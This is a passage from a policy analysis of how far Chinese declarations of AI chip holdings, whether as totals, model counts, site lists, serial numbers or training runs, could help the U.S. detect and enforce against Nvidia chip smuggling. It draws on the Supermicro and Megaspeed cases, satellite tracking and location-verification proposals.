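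In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion of servers corresponds to about 141,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table. At the same ratio, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. Some of those servers may also appear in the indictments and press reports, so adding them to the total could count them twice.

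Trade figures from one step earlier in the chain are harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reported Taiwanese data showing $2.74 billion of graphics processors going to Malaysia in April 2025. But Malaysia was building data centers, including some for Chinese tenants, and the data would show the same shipments whether the chips stayed there or were sent elsewhere.

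Records that name a buyer or seller are more useful to an investigator than totals, but they cover very little. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, inside larger contracts and through companies without the proper credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. In Asian trade data from 2023 to 2025, C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

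C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. The 50 shipments are worth less than half of one percent of the Malaysian gap. Public records can apparently provide names for a small part of the trade and a rough size for a much larger part, but seldom both for the same chips.

Researchers have also begun to look for traces of hardware in finished AI models. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported last month that they had found signs of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, in Chinese models. The B200, a Blackwell chip, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, far above the ceiling in the January 2026 rule. Such traces can indicate that a Chinese developer used a chip, but not whether the chip was smuggled to Shenzhen or rented in Malaysia.

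### What satellites can and cannot see

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, last updated in November 2026, tracks each building on one campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI dated the start of construction from an official ceremony in October 2023. It judged that the first building was operating by June 2025, partly because moving fan blades on the cooling towers left colored streaks in the satellite image. For a building that opened in May 2026, the evidence also included cars parked in front. By August 2026, three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips. Epoch AI predicted that a fourth building would open this month, based partly on a local government notice.

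Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* does the same for a second campus in the region, with 221 megawatts and an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. Together the two sites hold about 11% of China's total, which is 1.8 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's figures. So a Chinese list of large sites would probably include few that American satellite analysts didn't already know about.

An analyst could still learn from a declaration who uses a site and which chips it holds. Epoch AI can describe the chips at Ulanqab only as "possibly" belonging to ByteDance. It estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment, and according to TechSpot that estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans spin. It then has to infer the type of chip, because images don't show the inside of the building. The type matters because Huawei's chips use much more electricity than Nvidia's for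 the same amount of computing. If the 170 megawatts at Horinger powered Nvidia H100s, at about one kilowatt each, the site could run some 170,000 of them, with twice the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to the Huawei hardware there. An analyst who misidentified the chips would therefore misjudge both the site's computing power and whether its chips are American, which is what matters for export enforcement.

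Satellite imagery is also less reliable for finding smaller data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that it may begin to fail at around 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that, a data center is harder to distinguish from an ordinary building with air conditioning, and there are many more buildings to check. The paper notes that Epoch AI's catalog covers sites holding only 15% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, although Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accordingly recommends imagery as one of several tools for monitoring AI agreements.

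The 10-megawatt limit is a serious handicap in tracking smuggled chips. One dealer quoted in Epoch AI's sources described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000. A buyer of that size could put the hardware in a rented room. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled stock would fit into 66 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, but the published evidence doesn't show how much of it is in large clusters. A complete declaration would reveal more about smuggled chips than about any other part of China's holdings, but they are also the part Beijing could most safely leave out.

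### China's official total

Chinese officials publish figures for the country's computing power. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put AI computing at 1,590,000 petaflops (1,590 exaflops, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second) at the end of 2025.

As cited, the number has no stated precision. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the conversion has two obvious answers:

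- 8-bit: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 800,000 H100-equivalents
- 16-bit: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents

A 32-bit basis would give an even larger figure. If the official total is read as 8-bit, it is smaller than ChinaTalk's estimate for lawful and Chinese-made chips alone, so either the officials missed a great deal or ChinaTalk counted too much. If it is read as 16-bit, it is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for all chips inside China, including smuggled ones. The choice of unit changes the total by more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips.

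The total might also include chips that are installed but idle, or data centers that are still being filled, and it might omit chips that companies hid from the officials who compiled it. An accord would have to settle these points before a national total meant the same thing to both sides. Clarifying the existing figure would be much easier for Beijing than making a new declaration, and it might be almost as useful to outside analysts.

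### Chips that report their location

Location tracking could help Washington detect smuggling without an accord, though Beijing objected to it in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains the best-known method. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the processor, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

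Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, round trip, it can be no more than 500 kilometers away, which is consistent with a data center in southern Malaysia. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but not speed it up, so the chip in Hong Kong cannot pass for one in Malaysia unless someone extracts its key, which would take highly specialized tools. This method shows roughly where a chip is but not what work it is doing.

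The equipment for verifying chips' locations would be cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, of less than $1 million for the firmware update and around $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers. The servers would cost at most about $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with the sums involved in the smuggling cases.

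When a chip stops responding, BIS would know which chip it was and could ask the registered buyer where it went. CNAS points out that this would show which devices smugglers had taken and which exporters and later buyers were responsible. A basic declaration would leave out this provenance. But a chip may also stop responding because it is broken or switched off, and the lack of a response does not reveal a smuggled chip's new location. The method would also do little about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install the update, and it would give no information on Chinese-made chips. It is better suited to measuring new smuggling than the existing stock, which is where a declaration would start.

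The Chip Security Act would write some form of this into law. Its lead sponsors, Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton (FDD Action, 2026), introduced it in May 2025. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

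The bill has become less demanding. A text that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025 required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips. Commerce could also choose to have companies attest where the chips are. If it relied on those attestations alone, it would receive little more than the exporter certifications that McGuire already considers hard to disprove. Commerce would also have a year after enactment to act, up from 180 days.

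As of early December 2026, the act is not law. Its best chance is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) said that the Senate's package of amendments would include the act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On December 3, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time backed a slate of chip bills for the final package. Negotiators expect to release that text this month. If it includes the act and keeps the one-year deadline, the requirement might not take effect until the end of 2027.

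### What the government may know in secret

Classified intelligence could narrow every range given so far. Agencies can intercept dealers' messages, recruit people inside companies and obtain shipping records that no journalist will see, and these methods work on small clusters as well as large ones. ChinaTalk hopes that Washington secretly maintains a credible estimate, but outsiders can't tell whether one exists.

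Some evidence suggests that officials know about cases well before the public does. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to one customer long before the indictment. According to *AI and spies* (2026), a timeline of the recent Nvidia scandal, The New York Times reported in October that American intelligence officials suspected an executive linked to Megaspeed of passing information to Beijing, which China denies. PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reports that the company has since opened its own investigation. So the agencies were paying attention to at least one of the region's largest chip importers. But knowing about particular companies is different from knowing how many chips China has in total, and in June 2025 CNAS was still urging the director of national intelligence to make export enforcement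 a top priority for intelligence collection.

Beijing cannot see Washington's estimate either, and the published ranges would do little to help it judge whether the United States would notice chips missing from China's declaration.

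## What could Washington work out from each kind of declaration?

China could declare anything from a single number to a separate record for every chip. With each added detail, American officials could check the declaration against another source, such as Nvidia's sales records, satellite images or evidence from smuggling cases. This section first assumes that the declaration is honest.

### A national total

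Take a hypothetical case in which China declares 2.0 million H100-equivalents on its territory at the end of 2025. An analyst could subtract the chips with a known lawful origin. ChinaTalk puts foreign chips bought lawfully at 460,000 (90% range 395,000 to 570,000) and Chinese-made chips at 904,000 (560,000 to 1.1 million), which leaves

2,000,000 − 460,000 − 904,000 = 636,000 H100-equivalents.

That remainder is a rough estimate of the smuggled stock. The two ranges extend an average of 87,500 and 270,000 on either side of their central estimates. If the errors are independent, they combine to √(87,500² + 270,000²) ≈ 284,000, which puts the remainder between roughly 350,000 and 920,000. The true range is probably a little higher, about 410,000 to 990,000, because the range for Chinese-made chips extends further down than up, and fewer Chinese-made chips would mean more smuggled ones.

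Before any declaration, the best public range was Epoch AI's 290,000 to 1.6 million. The national total would narrow that range by more than half, mostly by ruling out the highest figures. Its midpoint would hardly move, but only because of the total chosen for the example. If China declared 2.6 million instead, the remainder would be over 1.2 million.

About 90% of the remaining uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from the Chinese-made chips. If Beijing declared those separately and gave a figure of 904,000, the range for the remainder would shrink by another two-thirds, to between 526,000 and 701,000.

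The remainder also contains whatever ChinaTalk missed. Its count omits the smallest Chinese chip makers, which makes the remainder too large, and includes chips that have burned out, which makes it too small. The conversion into H100-equivalents is a bigger problem. Based on specifications, ChinaTalk rates Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.77 of an H100. But DeepSeek's researchers concluded that it performs only 60% as well as an H100, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. If Beijing used the lower ratio for 650,000 of these chips, an analyst who didn't know that would underestimate the smuggled stock by about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

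For a declaration made today, Washington would also have to know what Beijing counts as its territory. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Chinese companies must keep most of their H200 allowance outside the mainland. The allowance is thought to be up to 100,000 chips per company. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that most must stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. If 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong, they equal almost the whole remainder in the example. Each sale needed a license, so American officials could subtract these chips, but only if they knew whether the declared total included them.

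### A count by chip model

Washington would learn far more from a count by model, because each model has its own legal history. Suppose China broke down the foreign chips in the same 2.0 million as follows. The declared figures are invented, and the figures for lawful sales of older models are ChinaTalk's estimates.

| Model | Declared | Lawful sales by end of 2025 | Unexplained chips | Unexplained H100-equivalents |
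|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 248,000 | 198,000 | 50,000 | 16,000 |
| A800 and H800 | 237,500 | 237,500 | 0 | 0 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 1,495,000 | 0 | 0 |
| H100 | 200,000 | close to 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| H200 | 120,000 | close to 0 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| B200 | 120,000 | close to 0 | 120,000 | 300,000 |

The last column adds up to the same 636,000. (The table omits AMD's chips, which account for about 22,000 lawful H100-equivalents.) But the analyst would no longer have to estimate how many chips Huawei made, and could be nearly certain about the H100s and B200s, which make up 500,000 of the total. Washington restricted the H100 before Nvidia was shipping it in volume, and has never opened a general route for selling the B200 to China.

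The A100 row is the least reliable. Nvidia sold that chip worldwide before October 2022, and ChinaTalk is less confident in its estimate of China's share than in its figures for later models, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. An excess of 50,000 A100s could be an error in that estimate. That many chips would matter little, because an A100 counts for less than a third of an H100.

How many of the H200s could have been bought lawfully depends on the date of the declaration. BIS dropped its presumption of denial only in January 2026, and deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). A declaration of 120,000 H200s before mid-July would therefore have been hard to explain by licensed sales. By late October, the licensed sales that Reuters reported would account for about 80,000 of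 them at the price assumed earlier, leaving 40,000 unexplained. BIS could make this comparison much better than an outsider, because licensed H200s pass through an American laboratory on their way to China.

Model names would also help show when chips were smuggled. Nvidia did not ship Blackwell chips in quantity until the end of 2024, so nearly every B200 in China at the end of 2025 must have arrived in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100-equivalents that year, while ChinaTalk estimates 312,000. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI assumes a larger share of Blackwells, so a count of B200s would settle much of the disagreement.

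A firm figure for the smuggled stock would also narrow the range for the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI had to guess. Public allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If at least 150,000 of those are real, and the smuggled stock is 636,000, investigators have found between 24% and 44% of it. With only a national total, the stock could be anywhere from 410,000 to 990,000 and the detection rate from 15% to 69%, which is not much narrower than Epoch AI's original range of 10% to 80%.

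### Sites and owners

A list of data centers would show American officials who has the chips, which satellites mostly can't show. It would be most useful if it gave the chip models at each site. Officials could then see whether a few large companies or hundreds of small buyers hold most of the restricted chips.

Investigators could also match listed owners to cases they already know about. One broker in Epoch AI's table, who called himself William, arranged 2,400 chips worth $120 million for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so big that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation. If an appliance company appeared on the list with a similar number of chips, investigators would have a probable buyer for that shipment and could ask what Nvidia's inspectors had seen. If the list showed that a company with military ties held licensed H200s, BIS would have evidence against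 the exporter's certification.

An owner's name is much less useful for tracing how the chips arrived, because the owner may be the third or fourth buyer. It may not show who uses them either, since a cloud company's site could serve hundreds of tenants.

Chips abroad are harder to account for. The largest unknown in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented computing is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. If Oracle owns those chips, they would appear only on a list of all the hardware that Chinese firms use. With such a list, BIS could look for sites above the threshold in its new remote-access rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers later changes of use, even by an operator that took no part in the original export. A data center that started serving Chinese customers after buying its chips could therefore need a license.

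### Serial numbers

With serial numbers, Washington could trace individual chips. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Supermicro, which typically build eight into a machine and sell the machines directly or through distributors. Investigators with a serial number could follow that chain in four steps:

1. Nvidia's records should show which server maker received the chip.
2. The server maker's records should show which machine it went into and who bought the machine.
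3. If the buyer was a distributor, its records should show the next customer.
4. That customer, perhaps a company in Malaysia, is the first buyer outside the trade. It may have kept false records or none, and the trail may stop there.

*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) recommended that BIS keep a registry of who owns controlled chips outside the United States, which would help it trace chips past the first buyer. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, no one was known to be tracking existing chips centrally.

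How much the first buyer's name is worth depends on the smuggling route. A shell company may have disappeared by the time anyone looks, whereas a working cloud company has premises, staff and bank accounts. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird expected cloud companies to divert about nine times as many chips as shell companies. Two large bulk buyers do account for most of the alleged smuggling since then, although investigators may simply find large cases more easily. (Their forecast for the size of the trade aged badly. They thought smugglers who aimed for large volumes could bring in 5,500 chips in 2025, with an upper bound of 200,000, and Epoch AI's median for that year is 280,000.)

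Serial numbers would also settle what happened in those two cases. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case explicitly say that $510 million of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China, but they do not explicitly say that the rest did. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of the other 50,000 went to China. Officials could count how many declared serial numbers match the two companies' purchases. They would then know how many of the alleged diversions were real, which would give them the detection rate almost exactly.

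Officials would not need the full list to find the main suppliers. If one front company had supplied 10% of the smuggled chips, a random sample of 50 of those chips would include at least one of its own with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

A random sample of about 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one from a company that supplied 1% of the chips. One proposed method of checking declarations has inspectors visit data centers and confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is there. If the inspectors wrote down serial numbers, they would also learn the names of the largest suppliers. Chips in the same room probably arrived in the same shipment, so the sample would have to cover many sites.

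Sales records can also be misleading. Singapore was the billing address for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in one fiscal year but the shipping address for only 2%, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. An investigator who looked only at invoices would send far too many inquiries to Singapore. A first buyer may also have resold its servers honestly, so a match would justify an investigation but not prove a crime.

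### Purchase dates and suppliers

A list with purchase dates and suppliers would show Washington who sold the chips to their owners inside China. Nvidia's records identify the first buyer, so investigators would only have to reconstruct the sales in between. If dozens of Chinese owners named the same dealer, and their chips had all gone first to the same company in Malaysia, investigators might have little left to work out about how the chips got from one to the other.

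Dates would also show how smugglers reacted to American policy. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of chips entered China between April and July 2025, while Washington was blocking the H20. Epoch AI had to assume how its annual estimates divided into quarters, and for 2024 it based the split on Nvidia's H100 production with a one-quarter delay. With actual dates, BIS could see whether purchases fell after an arrest or a new rule, and whether they recovered a few months later.

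This would also be the least reliable part of a declaration. A Chinese company may have bought its servers from a dealer who never said where they came from, and some buyers will have deliberately kept no receipts.

### Training runs

Use declarations would help much less with counting chips. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 H100s. If China declared such a run, Washington would learn that at least one Chinese developer could use that much computing power for a single job. But 32,000 is less than 2% of the 2.0 million in the example, and it sets only a minimum for the national total.

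Officials would need to know both the type of chip and the location of a training run, which matter more than its size. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports signs of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in every leading Chinese model, but such traces do not show where the training took place. A declaration that named only the hardware would not show this either. If the declared location were Inner Mongolia, the chips would almost certainly have been smuggled, but if it were Malaysia, the developer probably rented them, which was widely understood to be legal until last month.

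Declared training runs abroad would also settle a dispute over whether Chinese developers can use the computing they rent there for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubts that they can, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. A reader replied that the delay should not matter much and that Chinese limits on exporting user data were the more likely obstacle.

A declared run on Huawei chips would give Washington a measurement of how well Chinese chips work in a large cluster. Suppose 40,000 Ascend 910Cs performed 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Each chip would have averaged 1.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half of what an H100 achieves in practice. Washington could use that figure to correct the conversion that causes so much trouble in a national total. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips had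 delayed the training of its next model. Several declared runs of frontier size on Ascends would suggest that developers had overcome such problems.

### Which control is binding?

A binding control is one that limits what China can obtain or build. American officials could look for the binding control by asking where China's new computing power comes from. If most of it came from restricted chips, better enforcement of the chip ban would have the most effect. If developers did their large runs abroad, the remote-access rule would matter most. If most of the growth came from Chinese-made chips, the controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory would set the limit.

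The controls on chipmaking equipment should be the easiest to enforce. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out that the equipment is heavy, sold in small lots and difficult to install, while chips are small and made by the million. Memory also comes in small packages, and Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that it had become the real bottleneck. They estimated that Huawei's 910C needs about eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. By their figures, China had acquired 13 million foreign stacks, 7 million of them from Samsung in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the memory controls, but Huawei was using them up. They expected Changxin Memory to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

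Two declarations a year apart would test that forecast. Suppose China declared 800,000 more 910Cs at the end of 2026 than at the end of 2025. Those chips would need 6.4 million stacks, over three times what Changxin was forecast to produce. This could mean that Changxin had produced much more than forecast, that smugglers were bringing in memory, or that the foreign stockpile had lasted longer than expected. Any of these would be a reason to review the memory controls, but Washington could not tell from the count which was true.

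A low number could also mislead Washington. If China declared few H200s, that would not show that American licensing had kept them out, because Beijing itself refused most deliveries. According to Technopolis News, Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips.

### Huawei's chips from TSMC

Many of the processors in Huawei's 2024 and 2025 output came from Taiwan. An official who saw a large number of those chips in a declaration and concluded that the equipment controls had failed would therefore have been largely wrong.

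American rules bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B chip and found that TSMC had made the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order reportedly matched the die. Sophgo said it obeyed the law and had no direct business with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

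Government officials later told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million such dies for Huawei's shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would need about 1.9 million. By either estimate, TSMC made enough dies for all of these chips. Huawei also used dies from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, so not all of these chips used TSMC dies. But the two models account for over three-quarters of the computing power that ChinaTalk lists as Chinese-made.

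The memory was foreign too. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (October 2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies and Korean parts in several samples of the 910C. So a count of "domestic" chips would reflect a failure to screen TSMC's customers and a memory ban that left a month for stockpiling, even if it appeared to show the output of SMIC's factories.

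Serial numbers would not correct this mistake, because Huawei assigns them and keeps the records. Washington would need to take apart physical samples. Beijing is sensitive about that kind of work. It put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List for reporting on Huawei designs made at TSMC, according to American Affairs.

Later declarations would be easier to interpret than the first one. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of TSMC dies by about the middle of 2026, after which new Ascend chips would have to come from Chinese factories. Other Chinese designers kept using TSMC longer. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported last month that TSMC would stop some of their orders on its 16-nanometer and finer processes unless they obtained American licenses. So even in a declaration dated today, some of these designers' chips could contain Taiwanese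 silicon, which they may have bought legally.

### What a false declaration would do

If China left out every smuggled chip in the example, it would declare 1.364 million H100-equivalents and the subtraction would give zero, the result expected if enforcement had stopped all smuggling. The court cases would make zero hard to believe, but Beijing could omit somewhat fewer chips, or describe 190,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled hardware as Chinese-made, and stay within the published ranges. Without other evidence, a false national total would be almost impossible to detect.

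Lying about chip models would be harder. China could declare its H100s as H800s, which are equally fast at arithmetic, but Nvidia knows that it sold only about 116,000 H800s. Any H800s declared beyond that number would stand out, though China could still substitute H100s for H800s that had broken or left the country. For the same reason, China could not pass off many smuggled chips as H20s. Beijing would find it safer to leave smuggled chips out of its declaration, along with the small sites that house them.

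If declarations included serial numbers, officials could check each one against Nvidia's records. A made-up number would not match anything, but a copied one might. An investigation by The Information, cited by CSIS, found that smugglers who heard of an upcoming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. If China then declared the originals honestly, the same numbers would appear in two countries and reveal the copying. Inspectors could also have a chip sign a message with its private key. H100s have such a key, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that it is secure against a capable state.

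Washington could partly check purchase dates, since nobody can have bought a chip before Nvidia shipped it. It would have almost no way to check supplier names, and a false one could send American investigators after an innocent company. When declaring training runs, developers would be most tempted to lie about location. A developer that had used smuggled Blackwells in China could claim to have rented Blackwells in Malaysia before the rule changed. Washington could then ask the Malaysian operator, which probably depends on American licenses for its next chips and so has reason to answer truthfully.

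The risk of false declarations would weaken some inferences more than others. China has little reason to declare smuggled H100s that it doesn't have, so if it declared 200,000, Washington could reasonably believe that it had at least that many, though it would learn very little from a declaration of none. Figures for Chinese-made chips would be less trustworthy, because Beijing might exaggerate them to persuade Washington that the controls were pointless, or understate them to hide how much it can produce.

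## Would better information lead to better enforcement?

An accurate declaration would stop chips from reaching China only if U.S. officials acted on it, by charging a seller, blocking a buyer, pressing a foreign government or changing a rule. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's count. In both cases, officials had reason to be suspicious long before they took public action.

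### Supermicro

Prosecutors say that people associated with Supermicro, a California company, began conspiring around October 2023 to send servers to China without licenses. The servers went first to a Southeast Asian buyer, which the indictment calls Company-1. As Epoch AI notes, prosecutors allege that this buyer could not store or use as many servers as it ordered, and that brokers sent most of them on to China.

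Company-1 was the customer whose shipments BIS had put on hold long before the indictment. In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer inspected servers that were supposedly in storage. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that, according to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China and the conspirators had set out dummies in their place. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reported that surveillance footage allegedly shows two of the conspirators using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers so they could put them on the dummies.

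In March 2026 prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, contractor Ting-Wei Sun and a sales manager in Taiwan with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including obstruction of justice. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the trial has moved from November to March 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant. In August Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up the exports. They reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

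A Chinese declaration with serial numbers would have helped here. The officer could have compared the stickers with the list and found those serial numbers listed at a Chinese data center. But the list would have had to be recent. Prosecutors say $510 million of the servers reached China in April and May 2025, and a declaration from the start of that year would have missed all of them.

### Megaspeed

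Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to a letter from two Democratic senators that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. The Commerce and Justice departments gave their account of the case in a joint statement last month. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) and other reports give this chronology:

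- In 2024, Commerce's monitoring raised concerns about diversion.
- In May 2025, Commerce sought records of Nvidia's direct and indirect sales to the company.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. BIS inspected the company on site, and Singapore police separately interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.
- In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce to investigate.
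- Justice later took the lead with a criminal investigation, and Commerce suspended its own inquiry.
- On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List.

Seventeen months passed between the inspection and the listing. Cotton (2025) drew on a newspaper investigation that had already described near-empty offices and a Malaysian data center where American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes.

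The effect of the delay is uncertain. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, says suspending the inquiry let Megaspeed keep acquiring chips. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed directly by then, and Cotton wrote that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on smuggling. Megaspeed reportedly had a second supplier, the server maker Aivres, so both accounts could be true.

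Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips, and the American criminal investigation continues. The company says it complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm publishes the results, they could show whether the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's count left unexplained are missing.

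### What held Washington back?

Commerce could find out how many chips Megaspeed had bought and inspect those on site, but it could not trace the rest. A list of serial numbers for chips in China would have filled that gap. It is less clear that Commerce needed this information before acting.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, Defense and State departments had all wanted to restrict Megaspeed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, 2026). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), Cantwell accuses Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting those departments and cites reports that Commerce suspended its inquiry after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel. The joint statement credits Commerce's work under Lutnick. All these accounts come from interested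 parties. Bessent's also leaves out that an interagency committee decides additions to the Entity List by majority vote, although Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the rule.

Part of the delay has a more innocent explanation. Cantwell also says that Commerce suspended its inquiry after Justice asked for the case, and prosecutors often want regulators to hold off so that suspects are not alerted and witnesses do not have to testify twice. That would explain a few months. It does not fully explain why BIS could list Megaspeed in November 2026, while the criminal investigation was still open, but not a year earlier. The difference was the publicity. In the weeks before the listing, newspapers reported that American officials suspected Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over a personal relationship with her.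 Officials had known about the diversion concerns for two years, but BIS listed Megaspeed only after the public knew about them too.

If that reading is right, a confidential declaration might change little, because it would go to the same officials who already had the Megaspeed file and not to the newspapers.

Among the limits on enforcement, better information would help most with the shortage of staff. Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before, to cover licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement. The 2026 budget is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro indictment. As of 2025, the bureau had roughly 600 positions and about a dozen export control officers abroad, who carry out the on-site checks. For years, a single officer covered Southeast Asia.

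Because BIS has so few officers, where it sends them matters a great deal. Suppose 1,000 companies in a region import AI chips, 20 of them divert some, and BIS can make 50 visits a year. If it picked companies at random, it would find about one diverter on average. If a declaration with serial numbers narrowed the list to 100 companies, including 15 diverters, the same 50 visits would find seven or eight. BIS does not choose at random, so the actual gain would be smaller, but it would require almost no extra staff.

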